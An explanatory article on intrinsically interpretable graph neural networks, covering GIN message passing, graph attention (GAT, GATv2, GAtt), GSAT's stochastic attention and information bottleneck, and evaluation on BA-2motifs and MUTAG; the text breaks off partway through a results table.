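# Intrinsically interpretable graph neural networks: how attention, prototype and graph-filter designs explain their predictions

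## How graph classifiers work and what a built-in explanation is

An intrinsically interpretable graph neural network is a neural network that takes graphs as input and has a working part that people can read as an explanation of its predictions. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In a molecule the vector usually records the element, so if there were only three elements, carbon might be (1, 0, 0), nitrogen (0, 1, 0) and oxygen (0, 0, 1).

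Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, such as whether a compound is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations), based on its structure. Neural networks do this well but don't explain their predictions. *GNNExplainer* (2019), an early paper on the problem, argued that explanations can increase trust in decisions where fairness or safety is at stake and help people catch a model's systematic mistakes before deploying it.

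### Message passing and readout

A graph neural network (GNN) runs several rounds of message passing, in which every node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. A readout then combines the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, and a classifier computes the label from this vector.

Nitromethane is a simple example. Without its hydrogens, it has a nitrogen atom bonded to one carbon and two oxygens. Suppose each node adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. After one round, the nitrogen's vector is (1, 1, 2), which counts one carbon, one nitrogen (itself) and two oxygens. The carbon's vector is (1, 1, 0) and each oxygen's is (0, 1, 1). After a second round, the carbon's vector is (2, 2, 2). It now includes the oxygens, two bonds away, because the nitrogen's vector already included them. In general, a node's vector after *k* rounds depends on everything within *k* edges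 of it. A readout that sums the four vectors after the first round gives (2, 4, 4).

Real networks put learned weights into each round. The standard example, and the ordinary GNN against which researchers often compare the interpretable designs, is the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced. Its update for node *v* in round *k* is

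$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here *h* is a node's vector, 𝒩(*v*) is the set of its neighbours, ε sets the weight of the node's own vector, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network. With ε at zero and no MLP, this is the nitromethane sum. For the readout, GIN sums the node vectors after each round and joins the sums end to end.

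A sum can distinguish sets of neighbours that a maximum or an average cannot. With a maximum, the nitrogen of a nitro group (−NO₂) would look the same as that of a nitroso group (−NO), because the result depends on whether oxygen is present and not on how many oxygen atoms there are. An average preserves only proportions, so one carbon and one oxygen give the same vector as two of each. Xu and colleagues proved that a GNN of this kind can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a classical procedure for comparing graphs, also distinguishes them, and that GIN can distinguish every pair that the test can.

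Even if a trained GIN detects nitro groups perfectly, no part of it can be picked out and drawn as a nitro group. GIN stores what it has learned in the weight matrices of its MLPs. These matrices contain no nodes or edges. They specify how to mix the coordinates of a vector, and the same matrices apply to every node of every graph. The node vectors are also hard to read as pieces of a molecule. Even in the toy version above, they no longer count atoms correctly after two rounds: the carbon's vector counts two carbons in a molecule that has one, because the carbon's own contribution came back to it from the nitrogen. With a nonlinear mixing step in each round and twenty coordinates instead of three, no single coordinate has to represent anything a chemist would name. The readout then sums over all nodes and discards their positions.

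### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

A post-hoc explainer is a separate procedure that people run on a trained model to explain its predictions. One example is PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). For each edge, a small extra network takes the vectors that the trained GNN computed for the two end nodes and returns a score. The procedure samples subgraphs in which high-scoring edges are more likely to appear, feeds them to the GNN, and adjusts the extra network until the GNN's prediction on the subgraph matches its prediction on the full graph. The GNN doesn't change. The explanation is therefore one model's estimate of what another model does, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that this estimate can misrepresent how the model actually works.

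A built-in explanation comes from a component that the model uses in making its prediction. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) define such models as ones that produce a prediction and an explanation together, and note that the literature also calls them "inherently interpretable", "ante-hoc" or "explainable-by-design". These models are appealing because they don't rely on a separate explanatory model that could misrepresent the classifier. But Ji and colleagues point out that a component meant to represent contributions can, without further constraints, pick up spurious correlations instead. Researchers therefore also have to check built-in explanations for faithfulness, meaning whether they contain everything the prediction depends on and nothing else.

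Explanations also differ in scope. An instance-level explanation concerns one input, for example by identifying the three atoms in a molecule that account for its prediction. A model-level explanation is a pattern the model has learned over the whole dataset, such as a drawing of a nitro group not tied to a particular molecule. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) calls these two levels "local" and "global". An explanation at one level does not provide the other, because highlighting atoms in a thousand molecules does not state the rule by which the model combines the patterns it detects, and a drawing of a pattern does not show where it matched in a given molecule.

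### What the three designs store

Attention designs compute a score between 0 and 1 for each edge of the input graph. The score scales how much one node's vector contributes to its neighbour's update, and the user sees the graph with its high-scoring edges highlighted. Because the network computes these scores from each input, they give instance-level explanations and no stored pattern.

A prototype design stores reference cases, usually as vectors, and classifies a graph by how close the graph's vector is to each of them. These vectors are as unreadable as those in GIN. To show what a prototype represents, the model has to project it onto a graph, which in practice means finding and displaying a real graph or subgraph whose vector is close to the prototype.

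Graph-filter designs store small graphs, called filters. The model compares each filter with parts of the input using a graph kernel, a function that returns a similarity score for two graphs, and predicts from the scores. The filter can be drawn directly, but linking it to particular atoms in a molecule takes extra work.

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, describe the differences between five models roughly as follows. GAT is a graph attention network, ProtGNN is a prototype model, and GKNN and KerGNN both use graph filters.

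| Model | Component to read | How the model represents it | Part of the input compared | Comparison function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | none | – | – | – |
| GAT | attention mechanism | scores between neighbouring nodes | – | – |
| ProtGNN | prototypes | vectors, for projection onto input graphs | whole graph or sampled subgraphs | similarity of vectors |
| GKNN | graph filters | discrete node features and edges | neighbourhood of each node | various graph kernels, not differentiable |
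| KerGNN | graph filters | continuous node features and edge weights | neighbourhood of each node | random walk kernel, differentiable |

"Differentiable" means that ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the filters. GKNN, whose kernels do not allow that, needs a different training procedure.

### Scoring an explanation

When the correct explanation is known, the simplest check is how much the model's explanation overlaps with it. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of nodes that the two explanations share by the number that appear in either. If the correct explanation has five nodes and the model's has six, four of them correct, the two share four nodes and cover seven in total, so the IoU is 4/7, or about 0.57. For comparison, a useless explanation that marks every node in a 25-node graph would score 5/25, or 0.20. IoU compares sets of nodes, so a model that outputs graded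 scores also needs a cutoff.

Sufficiency and necessity test the explanation against the model, so they don't need a correct answer to compare it with. To measure sufficiency, Proszewska and Siddharth keep all the explanation's nodes, keep each other node with probability one half, and run the model on the resulting subgraph. Sufficiency is the fraction of such subgraphs that get the original label, so if 9 of 10 do, it is 0.9. To measure necessity, they remove the explanation's nodes and again keep each other node with probability one half. Necessity is the fraction of these subgraphs whose label changes, so if 4 of 10 change, it is 0.4.

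Both measures can mislead because a randomly thinned graph may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone. Proszewska and Siddharth chose their sampling to reduce this problem, but some of it may remain. Necessity can also understate a shape's importance when evidence is redundant. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), reviewing work by Faber and colleagues, gives the example of a graph that contains two shapes, either of which is enough to place it in its class. Removing one doesn't change the answer, however much the model relies on such shapes.

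### Three datasets with a known answer

Researchers usually construct the correct explanation themselves so that they know it in advance. Luo and colleagues built BA-2motifs by generating random graphs with the Barabási–Albert (BA) model, in which new nodes tend to connect to well-connected ones, and attaching a small shape to each graph. Half the graphs get a "house", a square with a triangle for a roof, and the rest get a ring of five nodes. The shape determines the class, so its five nodes are the correct explanation. The commonly used version has 1,000 graphs. Their nodes have no informative features, so a GNN typically starts with the same constant on every node and can only use the graph's structure to tell the classes apart.

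Azzolin and colleagues introduced BAMultiShapes, which has a harder rule. It also has 1,000 BA graphs, with houses, grids and wheels attached at random positions. Class 1 contains the graphs with exactly two of the three shapes. Class 0 contains plain graphs, graphs with one shape, and graphs with all three, so no single shape determines a graph's class. The planted shapes again serve as the correct explanation, though a plain graph has none.

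MUTAG consists of 188 real molecules, with about 18 atoms each on average, according to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026). The task is to distinguish mutagenic compounds from the others, and the correct explanation is based on chemical knowledge. Luo and colleagues treated nitro (−NO₂) and amino (−NH₂) groups as the correct explanation for mutagens and excluded carbon rings because they occur in both classes. They found no comparable motif for non-mutagens and left those molecules out of the scoring. The dataset they called "MUTAG" was a collection of 4,337 molecules that other papers call Mutagenicity, so results reported for MUTAG do not always concern the same data.

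### Why a correct prediction may not use the planted shape

All of these answers describe how the data came about or what chemists believe about them, not what a trained model does. A model can classify very well by other means.

A network that separates two classes only needs to recognise one of them. It can output "ring" by default and switch to "house" when it finds evidence of a house. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) observed this in *DT+GNN*, which replaces the MLPs inside a GNN with decision trees that a person can follow. On BA-2motifs, their model learned to recognise only the house and treated rings as graphs without one. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, describe this as a general tendency of GNNs. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports it for MUTAG, where the network under study predicted "non-mutagen" unless it found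 enough nitro groups. An explanation that marks the five nodes of a ring would have a perfect IoU but be wrong about how such a model decides. Its necessity would be close to zero, because deleting the ring would not change the prediction.

A classifier can also recognize a shape from only part of it. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, which creates a triangle and a square. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined an older benchmark with house shapes and found that the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. If a classifier relies only on the triangle, a perfectly faithful explanation marks three of the house's five nodes, so its IoU with the whole house is 0.6.

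A model might be able to classify the graphs in BA-2motifs by counting edges, without locating any shape. The graphs average 25.00 nodes and 25.48 edges, which almost exactly matches a tree of 20 nodes and 19 edges joined by one edge to a house (six edges) or a ring (five edges). If every graph had this form, those with a house would have 26 edges and those with a ring 25, so the edge count would be enough to separate them. A GNN that sums can count edges. If each node starts with the number 1 and adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, it then holds 1 plus its number of neighbours, and the total over the graph is 77 with a house and 75 with a ring. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trained a three-layer GIN on constant features with a sum readout and reached 100% test accuracy. Either house detection or edge counting could produce that result. *Do graph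 neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) describes a similar shortcut for a task in which the positive graphs contain both a house and a 3×3 grid. The grid has four four-node cycles and the house has one, so a model can identify the positive class by a total of five without recognising either shape.

The GNN that Azzolin and colleagues trained on BAMultiShapes in effect learned the rule "at least two shapes", when the true rule is "exactly two". It classified nearly every kind of graph in the training set well but got every graph with all three shapes wrong. Such graphs are rare and the test set happened to contain none, so the error did not affect test accuracy.

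## Attention weights between neighbouring nodes

Ordinary message passing, such as GIN's, counts every neighbour equally, whereas a graph attention network (GAT) learns a weight for each one. These weights belong to the edges of the input graph, so they seem to explain the network's predictions directly. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Graph Attention Networks* to classify nodes, such as papers in a citation network, more accurately. They mentioned interpretability as a possible benefit but left interpreting the weights to future work.

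### One layer of GAT

A GAT layer multiplies every node's vector by the same learned matrix **W**. It then computes a raw score for each node *i* and neighbour *j*:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^\top[\mathbf{W}h_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_j]\big)$$

The double bar joins the two vectors end to end, and **a** is a learned vector that turns the result into one number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Each node also counts as its own neighbour (a "self-loop"), so it can keep part of its own vector.

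The softmax function converts the raw scores into attention weights α, and the layer uses these to average the neighbours' vectors:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}h_j\Big)$$

Both sums run over the neighbours of *i*, including *i* itself, and σ is a nonlinear function. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

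If the nitrogen in nitromethane has raw scores of 1 for each oxygen and 0 for the carbon and itself, the exponentials are 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1. Each oxygen then gets a weight of 0.37, and the carbon and the nitrogen get 0.13 each. If **W** and σ change nothing, the nitrogen's new vector is (0.13, 0.13, 0.73), which is mostly oxygen. Each bond also has a separate weight for the opposite direction. The nitrogen's weight in the carbon's update is different because it is normalised over only the nitrogen and the carbon's self-loop.

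A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own **W** and **a**. Hidden layers concatenate the heads' outputs, and the last layer averages them. For a dataset of protein interactions, Veličković and colleagues used three layers with four, four and six heads, so every edge had 14 attention weights in each direction.

On that dataset, GAT reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.973. The same network with equal weights for all neighbours reached 0.934. Learned attention raised the score by 0.039, so most of the performance didn't depend on it.

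### GATv2 and the ranking of neighbours

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, showed that GAT's weights are less flexible than they look. If **a** is split into two halves, the raw score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}_1^\top\mathbf{W}h_i + \mathbf{a}_2^\top\mathbf{W}h_j\big)$$

The second term depends only on the neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so within one head, every node ranks its neighbours in the same global order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. The receiving node can only change how much the weights differ. If two neighbours' terms differ by 1, the higher one gets 2.7 times the weight when both sums are positive, and only 1.2 times when both are negative.

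This means a first-layer head that ranks oxygen above carbon at one atom does so at every atom in every molecule, because each atom's vector in that layer records only its element. A high weight there mostly reflects the neighbouring atom's element and depends little on the bond's surroundings.

GATv2, the version that Brody and colleagues proposed, changes the order of the operations:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

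GATv2 applies the nonlinearity between **W** and **a**, so the score can depend on the combination of the two nodes, and a neighbour can rank first for one node and last for another. To test this, Brody and colleagues built graphs in which every "query" node is connected to every "key" node. Each query has a letter, and the model must predict the number held by the one key with the same letter. GAT with one head could not fit even the training graphs, and with eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 with one head scored 100% on both the training graphs and new ones, even with 100 keys.

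GATv2 was also more accurate than GAT on all the real-world benchmarks tested, but a network without attention did best on some of them, including all the tests of predicting missing edges.

### From weights to a highlighted graph

A user needs one number per edge, but there are 14 weights in each direction. The usual approach is to average the weights over all heads and layers. For their plot, Veličković and colleagues instead summed the weights of the first layer's eight heads in both directions and drew thicker edges for higher totals.

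To turn a model's node scores into an explanation, Proszewska and Siddharth then rescale the scores to sum to 1, drop the lowest-scoring nodes up to a chosen share of the total, and keep the rest. They try shares from 10% to 90%. Where a correct explanation exists, they pick the share whose result best matches it. Otherwise, they pick the share with the highest sufficiency plus necessity. Overlap scores tuned against a correct explanation are somewhat optimistic, because somebody looking at a new molecule doesn't have one.

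GAT's attention weights got an IoU of only 0.20 on BA-2motifs, the same score as marking every node in a 25-node graph as important. Post-hoc explainers applied to GAT also scored low, between 0.20 and 0.26, so part of the problem may be that the network didn't rely on the whole planted shapes.

### Why a weight is not an importance

The attention weights into a node sum to 1, so their size depends on how many neighbours the node has. If attention is uniform and each node also attends to itself, the edge from a node's only neighbour gets a weight of 0.5, while a node with three neighbours gives each edge 0.25. The first edge looks twice as important, even though the model weights each node's inputs equally.

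This effect persists even when the learned scores favour some neighbours over others. In the nitromethane example, each oxygen had a weight of 0.37. In a nitroso group, which has only one oxygen, the same raw scores give that oxygen a weight of 0.58. The nitrogen–oxygen bond would look more important in the nitroso group, even if the classifier used nitro groups to detect mutagens.

An attention weight also doesn't reflect the length of the vector it scales. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long, even though its edge would look negligible in a drawing of the weights.

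An edge with a high attention weight may still have little effect on the prediction, because later layers may give the receiving node little weight, or the classifier after the readout may not use the coordinates that the edge affected. Attention weights are also never negative, so an edge that pushes the prediction towards "mutagen" and an edge that pushes it away can have the same weight and be drawn in the same colour.

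### Following attention along the computation tree

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAtt, a method that takes the later attention layers into account. It uses a target node's computation tree, which lays out all the steps that produce the node's final vector. The tree starts with the target at its root and branches from each node to its neighbours and itself, for as many levels as the network has layers. The same edge can appear several times.

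For each appearance of an edge, GAtt multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the weights between it and the root. It then adds up the results. If *A*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer *m*, with a row for each receiving node, the score of the edge from *i* to *j* for target *v* in a network with *L* layers is

$$\phi^{v}_{i \to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\;A^{(m)}_{ji}$$

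For the last layer, the product in brackets is empty and counts as 1 if *j* is the target and 0 otherwise.

In an example from Shin and colleagues, an edge leads directly into the target node of a two-layer network and has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer message arrives directly and contributes 0.25. The first-layer message must also pass through the target's self-loop in the second layer, which has a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The edge's total contribution is 0.475, while averaging its two weights would give 0.575.

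The difference is larger for an edge two steps away from the target. With the same two weights, and a weight of 0.25 on the next step, the edge would score only 0.225. Its average would still be 0.575, even though its second-layer message arrives too late to reach the target.

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues chose 100 target nodes in each of seven citation and web-page networks. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the raw attention score to zero before the softmax and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. They then correlated these drops with the edge scores. For GAT, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for edge scores from GAtt, and from 0.05 to 0.37 for scores from plain averaging.

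They also used two artificial tasks with known explanations. In BA-Shapes, the network classifies nodes by their position in house shapes attached to a large random graph, and the correct explanation is the house. In Infection, it predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

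| Test | Measure | GAtt | Plain average | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora citation network, GAT | correlation | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Cora citation network, GATv2 | correlation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| BA-Shapes, GAT | AUROC | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Infection, GAT | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Infection, GATv2 | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| MUTAG, GAT | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

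All the networks in the table have three layers. The MUTAG row is for graph classification with a sum readout, where Shin and colleagues sum each edge's scores over all target nodes. The AUROC in this row measures how well the scores predict which edges change the predicted class when their raw attention score is set to zero. On this test, plain averaging did no better than random scores.

For a three-layer model on Cora, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.64 when Shin and colleagues left out the multiplication along the path, and to 0.69 when they averaged an edge's appearances instead of adding them. The method can also work less well with more heads, which it averages in each layer before following the paths. On the Pubmed citation network, the correlation for a three-layer GAT fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

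GATv2's attention is more flexible than GAT's, but its weights were harder to use as explanations. For GATv2, correlations with the drop in confidence ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 across the seven networks. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to GAT's fixed ranking of neighbours, which makes its weights more predictable. GAtt was still fairly good at identifying the edges that could change GATv2's predicted class, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 1.00.

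A weakness of the faithfulness test is that it sets an edge's raw score to zero, which still leaves the edge with some attention. In the nitromethane example, the carbon's raw score was already zero, so the test would change nothing and the carbon would appear irrelevant whatever it contributed. If the raw score was negative, setting it to zero would increase the edge's weight. The high correlations therefore show that GAtt tracks the effect of changing attention, which is not quite the effect of removing the edge.

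GAtt still ignores both the classifier after the readout and the size of the vectors. In a one-layer network with a sum readout, its score for an edge is the attention weight, so the edges in the uniform example would still get 0.5 and 0.25.

### When all nodes have the same features

The featureless nodes of BA-2motifs are a special problem for GAT. Suppose that every node starts with the same vector *h*. The raw score is then the same for every pair of nodes, so a node with *d* neighbours gives each of them, and itself, a weight of 1/(*d* + 1). Its new vector is

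$$h_i' = \sigma\Big((d+1)\cdot\frac{1}{d+1}\,\mathbf{W}h\Big) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}h)$$

If all nodes start with the same vector, they all get the same new vector, however many neighbours each has, because a weighted average of identical vectors returns that vector. The same happens in each later layer. More heads don't help, because each head gives all nodes the same output. GATv2 has the same problem, since it also takes a weighted average.

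An average readout then gives the same result for every graph, and a sum readout depends only on the number of nodes. Houses and rings both have five nodes, so GAT cannot distinguish a base graph with a house attached from the same graph with a ring attached. GIN can, because it sums neighbour features instead of averaging them.

The attention weights in this case depend only on the number of neighbours. An edge between a node with one neighbour and a node with three has weights of 0.5 and 0.25 in its two directions, which average to 0.375. The highest possible average for an edge in a house is 0.33, for the bottom edge. A drawing of the weights would therefore highlight some edges to single-neighbour nodes in the random graph more strongly than any edge in the house.

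In practice, researchers give GAT extra features. Proszewska and Siddharth used no node features for the other models on the artificial datasets, but found that GAT needed them for good accuracy. Shin and colleagues gave each node in BA-Shapes its number of neighbours as a feature. This count supplies the structural information that averaging would lose.

The problem is milder for molecules, because their atoms have informative features, but it still occurs. If hydrogens are left out, the first layer computes the same vector for a carbon bonded to two other carbons as for one bonded to three.

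### When training leads attention to the right nodes

The discussion so far takes the learned weights as given. *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) is an early study of whether training produces sensible weights. Its models apply attention to nodes instead of edges. They give each node a weight, multiply the node's vector by that weight, and drop nodes whose weight is below a threshold.

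Knyazev and colleagues' simplest task was to count the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones. The ideal attention puts equal weight on every green node and none on the others. The training graphs had 4 to 25 nodes. Some test graphs were of similar size, some had up to 200 nodes, and some were large and also contained new colours. They ran the experiment 100 times and compared a GIN without attention, a GIN that learned attention only from the correct counts, and a GIN also trained to match the ideal attention.

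| Model | Accuracy, similar size | Accuracy, larger | Accuracy, larger with new colours | AUROC for finding green nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 96% | 71% | 26% | 0.99 |
| Attention learned from counts | 94% | 13% | 11% | 0.72 |
| Attention trained to match the ideal | 100% | 96% | 89% | 1.00 |

Good attention helped greatly on unfamiliar graphs, but attention learned in the ordinary way hurt performance. The result depended heavily on the random starting values, and a model that began with poor attention never recovered, even with longer training. Knyazev and colleagues attribute this to how attention scales the training signal. A node with a low weight has little influence on how the rest of the network changes, so the network adapts to the early mistakes instead of correcting them.

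The last column matters most for explanation. The model without attention has no attention weights to read, so Knyazev and colleagues deleted each node in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. This method found the green nodes almost perfectly, while the learned attention weights often missed them. On this task, a post-hoc check of the model without attention gave a better explanation than the built-in attention weights.

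They then used the deletion scores as training targets for attention, which doesn't require knowing the correct attention weights. With a different base network, this raised accuracy on the large graphs with new colours from 11% to 73%. The gains on real data were much smaller. On a protein dataset, accuracy was 74.4% without attention, 75.6% with ordinary learned attention and 76.2% with the deletion targets.

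These experiments show that a network can predict well on familiar graphs while attending to the wrong nodes. They don't test GAT directly, because GAT compares a node's neighbours and doesn't discard any nodes.

### What the user sees

In a drawing of nitromethane, some of the bonds would be darker than others, perhaps the two between nitrogen and oxygen. The drawing doesn't show whether a bond is dark because of a learned preference or because one of its atoms has few neighbours. It also doesn't show which head or layer the weight came from, or whether the bond counted for or against the predicted class. Two dark bonds could mean that the network detects nitro groups, or only that it gives oxygen a high weight wherever it occurs.

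The pale bonds are also easy to misread. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so the model passed messages along those bonds too, and hiding them in the drawing with a cutoff doesn't remove them from the calculation. GSAT, a later design, instead trains its scores to select a subgraph for the classifier.

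## Attention trained to select a subgraph

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes models that select a subgraph as having two parts, an extractor and a classifier. The extractor scores the edges to select a subgraph, and the classifier predicts the label from that subgraph.

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). An extractor gives each edge a probability of being kept, and a classifier predicts from a graph sampled with those probabilities.

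### One pass through GSAT

A GNN such as GIN first runs on the whole graph and computes a vector for every node. For each edge, a small MLP takes the vectors of the two end nodes and returns a raw score *a*. The sigmoid function turns the raw score into a probability:

$$p_{uv} = \sigma(a_{uv}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_{uv}}}$$

The sigmoid converts each edge's raw score into a probability separately, so all the edges in a graph can have probabilities near 1, or none of them. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a raw score of 0.85 gives 0.70. GAT's softmax instead makes the weights on a node's neighbours add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others.

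GSAT then draws at random whether each edge survives. A plain yes-or-no draw would block training, which works by measuring how a small change in *p* changes the loss, because a small change in *p* usually leaves the result of the draw the same. GSAT therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the draw with a smooth function of the raw score and a random number *U* between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \sigma\left(\frac{a_{uv} + \log U - \log(1-U)}{\tau}\right)$$

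The temperature τ controls how close an edge's weight comes to 0 or 1. Miao and colleagues set it to 1. An edge with *p* = 0.70 then gets a weight of 0.95 if *U* is 0.9, and 0.37 if *U* is 0.2. The weight exceeds 0.5 with probability *p*. At this temperature, thinning the graph weakens most edges but effectively removes few of them.

The same GNN runs a second time, multiplying each message by its edge's α. A readout and a final layer give the prediction. The two halves of the model share every layer except their last ones and are trained together.

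For molecules and for datasets with large graphs, Miao and colleagues give probabilities to nodes instead. They draw a value for each node and weight each edge by the product of the values at its two ends.

### The information bottleneck

If the loss contained only the classification error, the extractor could set every probability to 1 and pass on the whole graph. GSAT's loss has a second term to prevent this, which comes from the information bottleneck. According to this principle, a model should keep whatever in the input predicts the label and as little else as possible:

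$$\max \; I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

*G* is the input graph, *G*ₛ the thinned graph and *Y* the label. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half the molecules in a dataset are mutagenic, a subgraph that always reveals the class has one bit of mutual information with the label. β sets the size of the penalty for keeping other information about the graph.

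Nobody can compute these two quantities exactly for real graphs, so Miao and colleagues replace them with bounds. The first becomes the usual classification error (cross-entropy). The second becomes a penalty, summed over all edges. For an edge with probability *p*, the penalty is

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it compares *p* with a fixed prior *r*. If every edge survives at the same rate *r*, the pattern of surviving edges contains no information about which ones matter, and the penalty is zero.

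On BA-2motifs, Miao and colleagues used *r* = 0.5. If each of a house's six edges survives with probability 0.5, the whole house survives in only 1.6% of draws, and the classifier often has little information to use. Raising those six probabilities to 1 ensures that the house survives but adds a penalty of 0.69 per edge. Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges, so the weighted penalty in a 26-edge graph is 6 × 0.69 / 26 = 0.16. Keeping the house therefore lowers the total loss if it reduces the classification loss by more than 0.16. For comparison, guessing between two equally common classes gives a classification loss of 0.69.

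The penalty doesn't limit the size of the subgraph or require it to be connected. An earlier model, IB-subgraph, was trained on the same objective without random draws. Miao and colleagues argue that the lack of randomness favours small subgraphs, because the second term then measures only how varied the selected subgraphs are, and there are fewer possible small subgraphs than large ones. When they trained GSAT to distinguish graphs with two houses from graphs with three, it highlighted the separate houses.

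Ji and colleagues class both ordinary attention and the information bottleneck as ways of constraining coefficients that scale parts of the input. Attention requires the coefficients to add up to 1, which doesn't depend on the label, while the bottleneck ties them to the information needed to predict the label.

### Reading a score against the prior

For most datasets, Miao and colleagues used *r* = 0.7. The penalty for one edge, before multiplying by β, is then:

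| Probability *p* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

When an edge makes no difference to the classification, only the penalty acts on it, and its probability drifts to 0.7. A score of 0.7 therefore means "uninformative", although it looks like moderately strong evidence. A score near 1 means that keeping the edge helped the classifier. A score near 0 is also informative in a sense, because removing the edge must have helped the classifier enough to outweigh a penalty more than three times as large as the one for keeping it.

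The prior *r* also varies by dataset. It is 0.5 for BA-2motifs and MUTAG, so a score of 0.6 is above the prior on those two datasets and below it on the others. When the model scores nodes, it keeps a bond between two uninformative atoms with probability *r*², or 0.25 if *r* is 0.5.

Miao and colleagues rank the edges by probability and take as many from the top as the user wants, rather than using *r* as a cutoff. For their drawings, they rescale the probabilities within each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a graph's probabilities all lay between 0.69 and 0.71, its edges would still range from invisible to fully dark, even though the extractor had barely distinguished between them.

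Training can produce such a case. In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) point out that the penalty vanishes if every edge has *p* = *r*, and that a model can settle into this trivial solution. GSAT's training schedule reduces the risk by starting *r* at 0.9 and lowering it by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the training data) until it reaches its final value. Chen and colleagues also note that Miao and colleagues' released code doesn't implement the penalty formula exactly. They used the correct form in their own experiments and found that the two versions performed about equally well.

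### GSAT's results in 2022 and in a later re-run

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with three post-hoc explainers (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask) and two built-in designs (IB-subgraph and DIR). They used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores matched the known explanation. Most results are averages over ten training runs.

Besides BA-2motifs and MUTAG, the experiments used MNIST-75sp, in which each graph represents an image of a handwritten digit and the correct explanation is the digit's strokes. Spurious-Motif tests whether a model relies on misleading patterns. Each graph joins a shape (a ring, a house or a "crane") to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the shape determines the graph's class. Each shape appears with its matching base with probability *b* in the training data, but the pairing is random in the test data. When *b* is 0.9, a model that looks only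 at the base is right 90% of the time in training and a third of the time in testing.

The table gives AUROC for models built on GIN. "Fine-tuned" means GSAT started from an already trained GIN. The last column is from Chen and colleagues, who reran GSAT with the recommended settings.

| Dataset | Best other method, 2022 | GSAT, 2022 | GSAT fine-tuned, 2022 | GSAT re-run, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
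| BA-2motifs | 0.93 (GraphMask) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
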